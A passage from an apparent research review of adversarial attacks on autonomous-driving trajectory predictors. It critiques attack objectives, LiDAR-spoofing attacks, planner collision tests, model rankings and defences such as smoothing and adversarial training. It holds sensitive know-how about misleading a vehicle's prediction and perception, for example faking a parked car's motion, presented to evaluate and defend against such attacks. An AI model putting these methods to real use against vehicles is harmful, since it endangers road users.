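Cao et al. also argue, in general terms, that after a large change to the history, one can't tell whether the forecast changed because the model is fragile or because the history now describes different behavior.

The waiting cars in L-GAP show how much this can matter. If an attack pushes a waiting car forward at a constant acceleration until it is 0.84 m from its original position, the car is moving at 1.4 m/s when the model makes its forecast. A forecast that the car stops immediately has an ADE of 0.84 m against the recorded future, in which the car never moved. A forecast that it continues at 1.4 m/s has an ADE of 1.75 m. The attack on acceleration and steering produced an average ADE of 1.03 m, between these two values, so much of that error could come from reasonable forecasts of a car that is pulling away. The attack reached 4.05 m when it moved positions freely,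 which is too large for this explanation, but the motion it gave the cars is impossible.

### Keeping the recorded future possible

Schumann and colleagues address this by perturbing both the past and the future and requiring the altered future to stay within 0.9 m of the recorded path. For a waiting car, that path is a single point, so the car has to stop again within 0.9 m of it. This leaves little room to move as if pulling away, which may be why the error fell so sharply in the last row of the table.

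For a moving car, the constraint preserves the manoeuvre but not its timing, because it measures the distance to the nearest point on the path. The permitted changes in acceleration could put a car about 4 m further along than in the recording. A forecast that correctly anticipated this would be scored as about 4 m off at the last step, because the ADE still compares forecasts with the recorded future.

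The original search attack takes some account of the future, although Schumann and colleagues also write that earlier methods disregard it. When Zhang and colleagues check their physical limits, they include three recorded positions before the perturbed part and three after it. The car must therefore be able to rejoin its recorded path without breaking those limits. The re-implementation on L-GAP constrains only the past, so the original method might have produced a smaller error there.

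The version of AdvDO that fixes the end of the history offers a stronger guarantee. The attack changes how the car reached its current state but not the state itself, so the car can drive the recorded future just as well as before. This attack raised the ADE by 0.34 m to 0.60 m, compared with 1.32 m to 1.61 m when the end was free. Cao et al. conclude that the current state strongly affects prediction. Part of the difference may also arise because, when the end was free, some forecasts counted as errors were correct for the car's changed position. This version can't attack several predictions in a row, because the current position at one prediction becomes part of the history for the next.

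SA-Attack, by Yin and colleagues, ties the history to the recorded future at a single point. It begins with 20 random perturbations and uses PGD to look for a shape that misleads the model, with only a 1 m bound and no physical limits. It then simulates a car that follows this shape and ends at the first recorded future position. The simulated car steers towards a point ahead of it, at a distance of twice its speed. If that point is $h$ metres to one side, the desired curvature is

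$$\kappa = \frac{2h}{(2v)^2},$$

which gives a lateral acceleration $v^2\kappa$ of $h/2$. An offset of 1 m therefore calls for 0.5 m/s² at any speed, and the method avoids the impossible slow turns that fixed statistical bounds allow.

Across five combinations of model and dataset, the average ADE rose 120%, from 2.57 m to 5.66 m, and no history required an acceleration above 1.8 m/s². This would make SA-Attack gentler and more effective than most earlier attacks, but some of the error may come from how it produces gentle motion. Yin and colleagues sample the finished path at equal intervals, which appears to give the car a constant speed. Suppose the recorded car braked from 10 m/s to 4 m/s over three seconds. Equal spacing would make it seem to drive at a steady 7 m/s, which removes the braking from the predictor's input. It would also move the car's position halfway through those three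 seconds by more than 2 m, despite the 1 m bound on the initial search. Running the unperturbed histories through the same procedure would show how much error the resampling alone causes.

A learned model can replace explicit limits. *EL-Attack* (Bai, Tian and colleagues, 2025) trains an autoencoder on the Argoverse driving data to compress trajectories into a short code and reconstruct them. The attack changes the code, and the decoder turns the changed code into a history that should resemble real driving. One part of the code represents the gap to other traffic, and another represents the intention to go straight, left or right. The attack's objective combines displacement error with the distance between the forecast and a point in the lane ahead of the ego vehicle.

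None of the histories in 250 tests broke the physical limits. Bai and colleagues report success rates of 89.2% on the predictor VectorNet and 87.6% on the predictor TNT, compared with 85.2% and 72.4% for SA-Attack. The baselines for displacement error are less trustworthy. For VectorNet, the ADE and FDE under both versions of the search attack match, to the last digit, the values that Cao et al. obtained for AgentFormer with a map. For TNT, the values under the corrected version match those for Trajectron++ with a map. These are unlikely to be new measurements, because the predictors and the dataset are different.

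EL-Attack also makes the problem with the recorded future worse. It deliberately changes the code for the driver's intention so that the car is more likely to head towards the ego vehicle. If the decoder works well, the new history looks like that of a driver who intends to do so, and a good predictor should forecast that manoeuvre. Making the history realistic doesn't solve the problem if it fits a different manoeuvre from the recorded one.

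### Which objectives use the recorded future

Only some of the objectives use the attacking vehicle's recorded future trajectory, but all of them need a standard for calling a forecast wrong.

| Objective | Recorded future of the attacking vehicle in the formula? | When success indicates a fault in the model |
|---|---|---|
| ADE and FDE | Yes | The recorded future is still likely after the perturbation |
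| Lateral and longitudinal deviation | Yes, for both position and direction | The recorded future is still likely after the perturbation |
| Targeted | No | The target is an unlikely continuation of the perturbed history |
| False positive collision with the ego vehicle | No, but it uses the ego vehicle's recorded path | Cars with such a history rarely hit the ego vehicle |
| Collision between two forecasts | No | Road users in that situation would avoid each other |
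| False negative collision | No, it uses the altered future | The history contains signs of the coming crash |

Leaving the recorded future out of the formula therefore doesn't remove the problem. If a targeted attack makes a car drift left and the model then predicts the targeted left lane change, the attack succeeds even though the prediction is reasonable given the drift.

One alternative is to measure how far the forecast moves from the clean one, as Cao et al. do in an additional experiment. This needs no ground truth, but it counts even sensible responses to the new history as damage. Another is to measure the distance from the forecast to the nearest future the perturbed car could drive. A large distance would prove the forecast wrong, but a model like Trajectron++, which produces only drivable paths, would almost always pass.

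Human judgement could help establish the correct prediction for a perturbed history. The five licence holders in the AdvDO study judged only whether the perturbed histories broke traffic rules. A similar group could watch the histories and mark where they expect each car to go. If most of them expected the recorded future and the model didn't, it would be much harder to defend the model's error as a reasonable response to the perturbed history.

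## From prediction error to driving decisions

A forecast can be clearly wrong without changing how the ego vehicle drives, and average displacement error (ADE) does not account for this. If a model wrongly predicts that a parked car will pull out, the ego vehicle needs to respond only if the prediction puts that car in its planned path at about the time it would get there. Even then, the error has little effect if the ego vehicle was already braking for a red light, or if the next forecast corrects the error a fraction of a second later.

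### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

Ivanovic and Pavone (2021), in *Injecting Planning-Awareness into Prediction and Detection Evaluation*, give more weight to errors that affect the ego vehicle's plan. They start from a planning cost $c$, which is high for plans a driver would avoid. For nuScenes, the cost combines six features: distance from the lane centre, angle to the lane, distance to the goal, control effort, and current and predicted distances to other road users. They fit the importance of each feature to 128 scenes of human driving, so that the lowest-cost plan resembles what the driver did.

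The gradient of this cost with respect to a forecast shows how much the cost would change if the forecast moved slightly. Its size is the sensitivity $g_i$ of the plan to the forecast for road user $i$. The planning-aware version of ADE is then

$$\text{PI-ADE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i \,\text{ADE}_i, \qquad \text{for example with } f_i = 1 + \frac{g_i}{\sum_j g_j},$$

where $N$ counts the road users other than the ego vehicle. The same weights work for FDE and other measures. The formula needs a cost but no particular planner, so the score doesn't depend on one planner's quirks.

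In an illustrative simulation, another vehicle approaches the ego vehicle head-on. Two forecasts for it have the same ADE of 0.075, but one veers into the ego vehicle's path and the other veers away. Their sensitivities are 0.90 and 0.21, compared with 0.57 for the true future. Here Ivanovic and Pavone use the weight $f = 1 + \max(0,\, g - g_{\text{true}})$, which gives 1.33 for the first forecast and 1 for the second. The first therefore scores a third higher. (They write 25%, which is how much lower the second score is than the first.)

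Suppose that in the invented scene from the start, the cost is $\exp(-d^2/2)$, where $d$ is the closest predicted distance to the ego vehicle in metres. Prediction A comes within 1 m, which gives a sensitivity of 0.61, a weight of 1.60 and a planning-aware ADE of 2.9 m. Prediction B comes no closer than the real car does, so its weight is 1 and its score remains 4.0 m. The weighting narrows the gap, but the harmless prediction B still ranks as worse because every weight is at least 1, so the plain error always counts in full.

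This weight also gives more weight to false alarms than to missed collisions. If the car drifts into the ego vehicle's lane but the model predicts that it will go straight, the sensitivity is high at the true future and close to zero at the forecast. The difference is negative, so the error gets no extra weight. Using the absolute difference would give extra weight to both kinds of error. The bell shape of the collision terms causes another problem. A bell curve is flat at its peak, so a forecast exactly on the ego vehicle adds nothing to the sensitivity, while one slightly to the side adds a lot.

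The cost function that Ivanovic and Pavone learned for nuScenes also depends weakly on forecasts. Without the predicted distances, the largest error in the reproduced driving paths averaged 0.63 m in one coordinate and 0.70 m in the other. Adding the distances reduced these errors by about 4 cm.

### AdvDO with and without the weights

Cao et al. measured the effect of AdvDO with both kinds of metric. The table shows results for the stronger version of the attack, which fixes the car's state only at the start of the history.

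| Predictor | ADE, clean → attacked (m) | Rise in ADE | PI-ADE, clean → attacked (m) | Rise in PI-ADE | Rise in FDE | Rise in PI-FDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer with map | 1.83 → 3.39 | 85% | 1.38 → 2.05 | 49% | 51% | 38% |
| AgentFormer | 2.20 → 3.81 | 73% | 1.46 → 2.24 | 53% | 25% | 57% |
| Trajectron++ with map | 1.88 → 3.20 | 70% | 1.42 → 2.11 | 49% | 109% | 37% |
| Trajectron++ | 2.10 → 3.58 | 70% | 1.76 → 2.46 | 40% | 87% | 33% |

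The weighted errors rose less than the unweighted ones in seven of the eight comparisons. This would be expected from an attack that maximises plain ADE, because its objective does not reward aiming the error at the ego vehicle. Much of the added error probably fell where it had little effect on the plan. The exception is the FDE of AgentFormer without a map, which rose by 25% unweighted and 57% weighted. That model looks much less vulnerable than Trajectron++ without a map by plain FDE, but more vulnerable by weighted FDE.

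Only the increases in ADE and PI-ADE are comparable. With the weights Ivanovic and Pavone propose, PI-ADE can't be lower than ADE, yet it is lower in every row. Cao et al. probably used a different weighting, which they don't specify. Their weighted off-road rates, by contrast, are several times the unweighted ones. For AgentFormer with a map, the off-road rate for clean forecasts was 4.7% unweighted and 22.8% weighted.

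### Fooling several predictions in a row

A planner receives new forecasts several times a second, so an attack that fools only one of them may cause no more than a brief touch of the brakes. Zhang and colleagues therefore also ran attacks that maximise the average error over $P$ successive predictions:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p=0}^{P-1} E\bigl(\hat{Y}^{(p)}, Y^{(p)}\bigr).$$

Here $E$ is one of the six error measures, and $\hat{Y}^{(p)}$ is the forecast made $p$ time steps after the first. On Apolloscape, six predictions cover three seconds. Because their histories overlap, the joint attack perturbs only 11 positions, or 22 coordinates, whereas six separate attacks could perturb 72 coordinates in total.

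The straight-line rule shows why this weakens the attack. To make a car look too fast in one prediction, the attack moves the last position 1 m forward and the one before it 1 m back, which puts the forecast 8 m too far ahead on average. At the next prediction, the position that was last is second to last and is already 1 m forward. The new last position can't be moved more than 1 m forward either, so the car seems to drive at its true speed and the forecast is only 1 m too far ahead. Over all six predictions, the forecasts can't average more than 2.2 m too far ahead.

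In the experiments, the average lateral deviation fell from 2.49 m for a single prediction to 0.95 m for three seconds of predictions, and the average longitudinal deviation fell from 6.31 m to 1.55 m. The share of deviations above half a lane width fell from 53.6% to 22%. Averaging Zhang and colleagues' individual results gives single-prediction deviations of 2.80 m laterally and 4.51 m longitudinally. These averages seem more reliable, and compared with them, both deviations fell by about two thirds.

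The rise in ADE shrank by only two fifths. One possible reason is that ADE doesn't depend on the direction of the error. If an attack on the straight-line rule shifts successive positions alternately 1 m forward and 1 m back, every forecast is 8 m off, alternately too far ahead and too far behind. The acceleration limits rule out such a fast zigzag, but a milder one would still raise ADE at every prediction. It would do little for an attack that always has to push the forecast in the same direction.

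An average over successive predictions also doesn't show how long the model was wrong. In the example of the car that looks too fast, one forecast is off by 8 m and the other five by 1 m each. A tester could better judge whether a planner is likely to react by counting the consecutive forecasts whose error exceeds some threshold.

### Two planners in 150 scenes

Cao et al. fed the attacked forecasts to two planners and counted the outcomes for the ego vehicle in 150 nuScenes scenes. One planner follows rules and keeps to the middle of a lane. The other can leave the lane and uses model-predictive control (MPC), which relies on a model of the vehicle to calculate the controls that would best follow a candidate path. Each planner ran once with a single six-second plan and once with a new plan every 0.5 seconds. With replanning, the attack had to work for six successive predictions.

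| Planner | Replanning | Collisions | Ego vehicle left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | None | 26 of 150 (17%) | Never, by design |
| MPC | None | 10 of 150 (7%) | 43 of 150 (29%) |
| Rule-based | Every 0.5 s | 12 of 150 (8%) | Never, by design |
| MPC | Every 0.5 s | 7 of 150 (5%) | 23 of 150 (15%) |

The MPC planner collided far less often than the rule-based planner, whose collisions Cao et al. attribute to its inability to dodge oncoming traffic. But without replanning, the MPC planner left the road in 43 scenes, presumably often to avoid a car that was never going to be there. The planner thus strongly influences whether a bad forecast leads to a collision or to driving off the road, and a test that counts only one of these outcomes can rank planners in the wrong order.

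Replanning roughly halved the rule-based planner's collisions and the MPC planner's off-road cases. It isn't clear how much of this is due to the new plans, because the attack also became harder when it had to work on six predictions. Running the attack on six predictions without replanning would separate the two effects. The change from 10 to 7 collisions is small enough to be due to chance.

The biggest gap is that Cao et al. give no counts for the same planners without an attack. A car that follows a six-second plan without updating it will sometimes hit something or leave the road even with ordinary forecasts, whose final error averages about four to five metres for these models. If the MPC planner left the road in, say, 35 scenes without an attack, the attack was responsible for only a small part of the 43 off-road scenes.

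### What replay leaves out

In these simulations, every other car repeats its recorded motion whatever the ego vehicle does, which exaggerates some crashes. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 10 m/s, with another car 15 m behind at the same speed, and a false alarm makes the ego vehicle brake at 6 m/s². It stops after 8.3 m. The replayed car continues at 10 m/s and hits it 2.3 seconds after the braking began. A driver who reacted after one second and braked equally hard would stop 5 m short. Cao et al. illustrate a rear-end collision of this kind, in which the ego vehicle stops because of a wrong forecast.

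Replay can also understate danger. A real attacker could adjust to the ego vehicle's response, for example by closing in once it starts to swerve. Other drivers could add to the danger by swerving to avoid a car that brakes for no visible reason.

The predictor's input becomes less realistic too. After the ego vehicle has braked or changed lanes, the replayed cars still behave as if it were in its recorded position, so the model may forecast their motion less accurately for reasons unrelated to the attack. Simulated cars that react to the ego vehicle would avoid these problems, but the results would then depend on how well the simulator imitates drivers.

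### A reproduction on Apollo

Zhang and colleagues also tested their attack on version 6.0 of Baidu Apollo in the LGSVL driving simulator. Apollo's predictor is a recurrent network that uses two seconds of history at ten samples per second. The attacking vehicle drove a perturbed trajectory, Apollo wrongly predicted a lane change, and the simulated ego vehicle braked.

This demonstration is better evidence of an effect on driving than the braking case studies, in which Zhang and colleagues worked out the response from Apollo's planning logic. It shows that at least one attack works against a full driving system that was not built for the experiment. But it covers only one scene, and Zhang and colleagues report neither how hard the car braked nor how many attempts failed, so it does not show how often such an attack would work.

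### Attacks through the LiDAR

The attacks described so far require someone to drive a car along a precise path. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (Lou, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) instead interferes with the ego vehicle's laser scanner (LiDAR) readings, so that the software misjudges the position and heading of a parked car. The predictor then receives a false history for that car and may forecast that it will drive off.

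The attack minimises the distance between the parked car's predicted path and the ego vehicle's planned path. This resembles a targeted attack in which the ego vehicle's plan is the target.

In tests on 100 nuScenes scenes, the collision rate reached 63%. This is the share of forecasts that overlap with the ego vehicle's original plan at some future time step, so no simulated car crashed. The planner is meant to change its plan in response to such a forecast, and Lou and colleagues also measured these changes. In a weaker setting of the attack, more than half of 400 plans changed to what they classify as sudden braking, sudden acceleration or a lane change. The collision rate in apparently the same setting was 40%, which suggests that the planner also reacted to near misses. However, their threshold for sudden braking is low, since a plan counts if it falls 2 m behind the original. Over three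 seconds, a deceleration of less than 0.5 m/s² would be enough.

Lou and colleagues also tested the attack with a real car driving past at about 5 or 10 km/h. The planned path changed by more than 1 m in 18 of 20 runs. They fed the recorded sensor data to the driving software, so this result concerns the software's plans, not how the car drove.

Their attack optimises only the most recent state in the history, because the forecast is most sensitive to it. In 2025, *Enduring, Efficient and Robust Trajectory Prediction Attack in Autonomous Driving* (Yu, Han and colleagues) extended the approach to five successive predictions. It keeps the distance objective but optimises the latest state separately for each prediction, then looks for a way to produce all five errors together. In 50 nuScenes scenes, the collision rate was 64%, compared with 42% for the 2024 method. Averaged over four successive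 time steps, the rates were 53% and 26%.

The newer attack's advantage over several time steps is fairly convincing, because it did better at each of the four. The size of the gap at a single step is less certain. When Yu and colleagues raised the number of candidate solutions in the search from 10 to 15, the rate fell from 64% to 44%, and with 20 it rose to 68%. With only 50 scenes, differences of this size may be partly noise. On AgentFormer, which neither attack was designed for, the newer attack reached 26% and the older one 28%.

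These rates are far above the 2% that Schumann and colleagues found for false positive collisions, but the attacks differed greatly in the motion they could create. A false LiDAR reading can make a parked car seem to jump by up to a metre or turn around between two frames, which no driver could do. The high rates therefore reflect both perception and prediction. When a predictor receives such a history, the perception software has already failed, although the predictor could still reject physically impossible motion.

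### Searching for a crash directly

A tester can also search directly for situations in which the whole driving system fails, rather than target the forecast. *AdvSim* (2021), by Wang, Pun and colleagues, alters the behaviour of other vehicles within physical limits and simulates the sensor data that the ego vehicle would receive. Perception, prediction and planning all run on this data, and the search looks for behaviour that leads to collisions or uncomfortable driving. The search needs no gradients, so it suits systems whose components don't pass gradients to one another, but Cao et al. call this kind of search slow and unreliable.

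STRIVE, by Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), searches for risky situations using a traffic model trained on recordings. The model turns a short code into the motion of the cars in a scene, and the search adjusts the code until a collision is imminent. Cao et al. object that recordings contain few dangerous situations, so the model may produce unrealistic ones, and show an example in which a car drives in the wrong lane to hit the ego vehicle. Their concern is reasonable, but they developed a competing method, and a single example doesn't show how common the problem is.

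A system-level search finds failures that matter, but it doesn't identify the component at fault. The ego vehicle may have crashed because it failed to detect a car, predicted the car's path wrongly or planned badly, or because the crash was unavoidable. The search also tends to exploit the weakest component. If a planner can't avoid oncoming traffic, the search can keep producing head-on collisions even when the forecasts are good. A cautious planner can mask a poor predictor's errors, which reappear when developers install a less cautious planner.

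With prediction-level objectives, by contrast, a large error can be attributed to the predictor if the attack changes only the history and the recorded future is still the correct answer. Determining whether that error would cause a crash requires adding a planner.

Changing only the predictor can show how prediction errors affect driving decisions. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, trained a predictor to resist attacks and tested it with a planner. They report significantly fewer collisions and off-road cases, which suggests that bad forecasts had caused some of those seen before this training.

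A tester could also replace the attacked forecast with the path each car will actually follow, which is already known in a replayed scene. If the crash no longer happens when the planner runs again, the forecast contributed to it. If it still happens, the tester should next examine the planner and check whether any manoeuvre could have prevented the crash.

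## Comparing models and defences under different objectives

The table lists the scores of predictions A and B from the invented scene. The last column shows which one each attack would select.

| Attack objective | Prediction A | Prediction B | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADE | 1.83 m | 4.0 m | B |
| FDE | 3.7 m | 6.0 m | B |
| Left deviation | 1.83 m | 0 m | A |
| Rear deviation | 0 m | 4.0 m | B |
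| Distance to a lane-change target | 0.08 m | 5.26 m | A |
| Distance to a braking target | 5.27 m | 0 m | B |
| Closest approach to the ego vehicle | 1.00 m | 3.83 m | A |

(The false negative collision attack is missing because its score also depends on the path the car actually drives.)

Which of the two predictions is worse depends on the objective, even when the car, scene and predictor are the same. If an attack that maximises average displacement error (ADE) produces prediction B, the tester still doesn't know whether another perturbation would make the model predict A, the false cut-in.

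### Beating an attack at its own measure

One might at least expect each attack to be the best at raising its own measure. In the L-GAP experiments of Schumann and colleagues, it often wasn't. These are the results for attacks on acceleration and steering with the future constrained:

| Attack objective | ADE (m) | FDE (m) | Largest change to a past position (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 0.115 | 0.283 | – |
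| ADE | 0.250 | 0.470 | 0.150 |
| False positive collision | 0.295 | 0.504 | 0.214 |
| FDE | 0.581 | 0.943 | 0.459 |

Both of the other attacks raised ADE more than the attack on ADE did. This is most surprising for the false positive collision attack, whose formula doesn't contain the attacking vehicle's true future. The FDE attack produced the higher ADE in six of the eight combinations of limits that Schumann and colleagues tested.

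Each result is only a lower bound on the worst case, so a tester who has run several attacks should report the maximum of each measure over all of them, which requires no further attack runs.

The optimiser settings may explain much of the gap. In plain PGD, each step is the step size times the gradient, so an objective with a larger gradient moves the perturbation further per round. Under the straight-line rule with L-GAP's twelve future steps, moving the last observed position forward and the one before it back by the same distance shifts the last predicted point by 25 times that distance and the average point by 14 times. Both objectives start with the same step size, 0.01, which shrinks by 1% per round for 100 rounds. The step sizes add up to only 0.63, so a search with a small gradient could run out of rounds before it converges.

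The penalty that keeps the car within 0.9 m of its path probably matters too. It has no weighting factor in the formula, so it has the same strength under both objectives, while the ADE objective is only about half as strong as the FDE one. This would keep the ADE search closer to the original history, as in the table. Without the constraint on the future, both attacks moved positions by about 0.85 m, close to the limit, and produced almost the same ADE.

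If this explanation is right, the ADE search found a reasonable compromise between ADE and a penalty rather than getting stuck, but the tester wanted to know the worst ADE alone. An easy check is to maximise ten times the ADE, which targets the same failure but makes the penalty a tenth as important. The attacked ADE should then rise well above 0.25 m.

### Model rankings

Trajectron++ is more accurate than FQA on clean Apolloscape and NGSIM data but less accurate under an ADE attack. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the order of some models also reverses between attack objectives. The table ranks their four nuScenes models by error under attack, where 1 is the lowest error.

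| Predictor | ADE | FDE | Left | Right | Front | Rear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ with map | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| FQA | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| GRIP++ | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Trajectron++ | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Trajectron++ with a map is the most robust of the four models by ADE and FDE, but it ranks last or second to last in every direction. Its low clean error, the error present before the attack, probably explains the difference. ADE includes this error, and the map removes much of it. In the directional scores, clean errors to opposite sides mostly cancel, so these scores mainly measure how far the attack moved the forecast. The attack moved this model's forecasts further longitudinally than those of the other three.

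The more useful ranking depends on the purpose. The model with the map is the best of the four for a planner that needs forecasts close to the truth, but it may be one of the worst for a developer worried about faked braking or acceleration. Some of the gaps are too small to rely on (the two versions of Trajectron++ differ by 2 cm under the left attack), and each model was tested on only 100 scenes.

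On Apolloscape, FQA has the lowest error under attack for all six objectives, but which model is worst depends on the objective. Trajectron++ is clearly the worst in both lateral directions, while GRIP++ is slightly worse than Trajectron++ in both longitudinal directions.

### Perturbations computed for another model

An adversary without access to a company's predictor could compute the perturbation for a different model and hope it transfers. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Apolloscape. For each of their six measures, they divided the error on the receiving model by the error on the model they had computed the perturbation for, then averaged the six ratios.

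| Receiving model | Perturbation from FQA | Perturbation from GRIP++ | Perturbation from Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQA | 100% | 60.8% | 64.7% |
| GRIP++ | 42.8% | 100% | 39.5% |
| Trajectron++ | 16.5% | 15.5% | 100% |

Scores within a column are comparable because they share the same denominators. When the perturbations come from GRIP++, FQA's score is about four times that of Trajectron++. FQA is therefore the less robust of the two against these perturbations, although it was the most robust model on this dataset under direct attacks. A developer would choose FQA to defend against an attacker with full access to the model, but Trajectron++ if the only concern were perturbations generated on another model.

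Zhang and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer poorly to Trajectron++ because it uses more features than the other models, so a perturbation optimised on fewer features can't fully reproduce the error. They also attribute its weakness under direct attack to the extra features, which give an attacker more to exploit. These explanations are compatible because only an attacker with access to the model can exploit the extra features.

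However, the score is flawed because it includes the receiving model's clean error, so a perturbation with no effect would still score above zero. Judging by the average errors, such a perturbation from GRIP++ would score about 11% on FQA and 7% on Trajectron++. The 15.5% for Trajectron++ is therefore close to no transfer, and subtracting the clean error would make the difference between the two models larger.

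### The STEP benchmark

*STEP* (Schumann, Mészáros and colleagues, 2025) introduced a software platform that trains and tests predictors under identical conditions. One of its experiments compares four predictors from 2022 and 2023 on roundabout recordings from rounD. ADAPT and FJMP forecast all road users jointly, AutoBot can also do so, and Wayformer forecasts them one at a time.

The attacks perturb acceleration and steering and constrain the future trajectory. The attack objective is not given in the description of the experiment, and the only reported measure is the average displacement error (ADE) of the best of six forecasts. The attacks need gradients, which FJMP's preprocessing blocks, so FJMP was tested only on perturbations computed for the other models.

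| Predictor | Clean (m) | Own attack, 0.25 m limit (m) | Own attack, 1 m limit (m) | Attacks on other models, 1 m limit (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 1.74 | 1.82 | 2.32 | 1.79–1.83 |
| AutoBot | 1.65 | 14.48 | 14.49 | 14.49 |
| Wayformer | 1.36 | 10.18 | 10.23 | 10.16–10.31 |
| FJMP | 2.02 | – | – | 12.52–12.66 |

Wayformer is the most accurate model on clean data, but ADAPT is by far the most accurate under attack. Schumann and colleagues conclude that ADAPT's architecture seems innately more robust. They also warn that an adversary may not need access to the model in the vehicle, because perturbations computed for one model work well on others.

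The numbers for AutoBot and Wayformer don't look like attack results, though. Quadrupling the limit should allow a stronger attack, but it raises AutoBot's error by less than 2 cm. A perturbation computed for a model should normally increase that model's error more than one computed for another model, but Wayformer's error is highest under the perturbation computed for ADAPT. ADAPT's results match both expectations.

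The errors may come from something all the perturbed histories share, regardless of the attack's objective. Schumann and colleagues suggest that some perturbations slightly improved ADAPT's forecasts because the procedure also smooths the trajectories to keep accelerations and curvatures reasonable. The same smoothing might greatly increase the other three models' errors. Passing the recorded histories through the procedure with the perturbation set to zero would settle this. If AutoBot's error still jumped to 14 m, the weakness would be serious but would not depend on an adversary.

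ADAPT's advantage also depends on the dataset. In the 2026 experiments on L-GAP, Schumann and colleagues measured a higher ADE for ADAPT than for Trajectron++ at every perturbation limit.

All such rankings call for caution because they may change with the training data. In another part of the STEP study, Schumann and colleagues trained the same models nine times on different parts of the Argoverse 2 driving data. AutoBot's clean scores varied widely, and FJMP came out better or worse than Wayformer depending on the split. The robustness table doesn't show this variation. A gap between 2 m and 10 m would probably remain after retraining, but a gap of 10% or 20% might not.

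### What each defence was tested against

A defence can work against one objective and fail against another. The table shows which objectives researchers used to build and test five defences.

| Defence | Objective used to build it | Objectives used to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing and augmentation (Zhang and colleagues, 2022) | None | ADE, FDE and four directions |
| Adversarial training (Jiao and colleagues) | ADE, right or front | ADE, right and front |
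| Adversarial training (Cao and colleagues) | Squared displacement error | Displacement error |
| Randomised smoothing (Schumann and colleagues, 2026) | None | ADE |
| TrajRS certificates (Zhang and colleagues, 2026) | None | ADE and FDE |

The main experiments in these papers include no targeted attacks and no attacks with a collision objective.

### Smoothing and data augmentation

Zhang and colleagues designed their defences around the frequent changes of acceleration in their perturbed histories. Their data augmentation added random perturbations to some training histories, within the same limits as the attack. Their smoothing averaged neighbouring positions, either in both training and testing or only in testing. They decided against adversarial training, partly because they considered it too specific to one attack goal.

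In their tests, the attacker knew about the defence and included it in the search. Combining augmentation and smoothing during training reduced the attacked errors on Apolloscape by 26%, averaged over all six measures, and raised the clean errors by 11%. Smoothing only at test time reduced the attacked errors by just 13% and raised the clean errors by 28%. They then smoothed only the histories that a simple detector flagged for high variance in acceleration. This reduced the attacked errors by 12% and raised the clean errors by only 6%, even though the detector missed 12% of the attacked histories and flagged 27% of the normal ones.

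The detector's performance depends on the type of attack more than these numbers indicate. It looks for uneven acceleration, which is typical of attacks that change positions. An attack that changes acceleration and steering gently, or that adds a penalty for uneven acceleration, should be harder to detect.

An average over six objectives also can't show whether a defence works against all of them. Jiao and colleagues re-tested these methods on Argoverse and scored each objective separately. The table gives the change relative to the undefended model.

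| Defence | ADE attack | Right attack | Front attack | Clean ADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing in training and testing | −10% | −13% | −15% | +5% |
| Smoothing in testing only | −16% | −55% | −6% | +17% |
| Random augmentation | −11% | −34% | −14% | +8% |
| Learned augmentation | −12% | −55% | −28% | +75% |
| Standard adversarial training | −27% | −60% | −35% | +17% |
| SSAT | −32% | −63% | −53% | +22% |

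(Learned augmentation uses a network to generate additional histories. SSAT is Jiao and colleagues' own method.)

Smoothing at test time more than halved the error under the right-deviation attack but barely reduced it under the front-deviation attack. This is probably because Argoverse has ten samples per second, so smoothing can remove small sideways wiggles but not a slight, steady change of speed. Two of Zhang and colleagues' case studies suggested the reverse, since smoothing worked against a fluctuating speed but not against a smooth sideways drift. The effectiveness of smoothing therefore probably depends on how smooth the perturbation is, not on its direction.

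On the newer Argoverse 2 data, random augmentation reduced the error under the ADE attack from 4.52 m to 3.52 m but increased the error under the front attack from 3.17 m to 4.24 m. This is a single result, and Jiao and colleagues don't discuss it. If it is correct, a developer who tested only against the ADE attack would have adopted a defence that makes it easier to fake acceleration.

### Adversarial training in one direction

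Jiao and colleagues trained models against ADE, right and front attacks and tested each model against all three, so theirs is the most informative cross-objective test among these defences. Each cell gives the error in metres after standard adversarial training, then after SSAT.

| Trained on | ADE under ADE attack | Right deviation under right attack | Front deviation under front attack |
|---|---|---|---|
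| No attacks | 5.17 / 5.16 | 1.58 / 1.66 | 3.59 / 3.78 |
| ADE attacks | 3.76 / 3.24 | 0.83 / 0.73 | 2.66 / 1.45 |
| Right attacks | 4.28 / 4.02 | 0.59 / 0.59 | 3.01 / 2.52 |
| Front attacks | 3.33 / 3.28 | 0.60 / 0.52 | 1.64 / 1.30 |

With standard training, the model trained on front attacks resisted ADE attacks better than the model trained on ADE attacks did. Zhang and colleagues' worry about attack goals was justified for the right attack but not for the front attack. Training on the right attack did little to help the model resist the other two.

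This may be because most of the error that an ADE attack causes is longitudinal, and a front attack gives a clearer training signal by pushing consistently in one direction. Alternatively, the model may have learned to predict slightly less progress for every car, which would lower its front deviation without making it any less sensitive to perturbations. The improvement against ADE attacks, which can push forecasts either way, suggests that this bias doesn't explain the whole effect. Testing with a rear attack would show how much it explains, because a model with this bias would do worse there.

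SSAT adds a network that compresses the model's internal features into a short code and generates the forecast from this code. One part of the code represents the time headway to the vehicle in front, another represents the choice between left, right and straight on, and the rest has no fixed meaning. If an attack changes the predicted manoeuvre, training gives more weight to correcting the code. SSAT helped the model trained on ADE attacks most, reducing its front deviation to 1.45 m, compared with 2.66 m after standard training.

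The manoeuvre and headway labels seem to contribute only a little. A version without them, also trained on ADE attacks, reached 3.48 m, 0.74 m and 1.49 m on the three tests. Most of the improvement over standard training therefore comes from the compressed code and the distributions it must follow.

Jiao and colleagues treat the recorded future as the correct answer for every attacked history because they consider the perturbation very small. However, it can be up to 1 m, which is enough to make a car that is driving straight appear to drift. Training then teaches the model to ignore this drift, even though a real lane change begins the same way. This may partly explain why the trained models have higher error on unattacked histories. A test on real lane changes, or with the false negative collision objective, would show whether the model has become robust or merely slow to respond to real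 manoeuvres.

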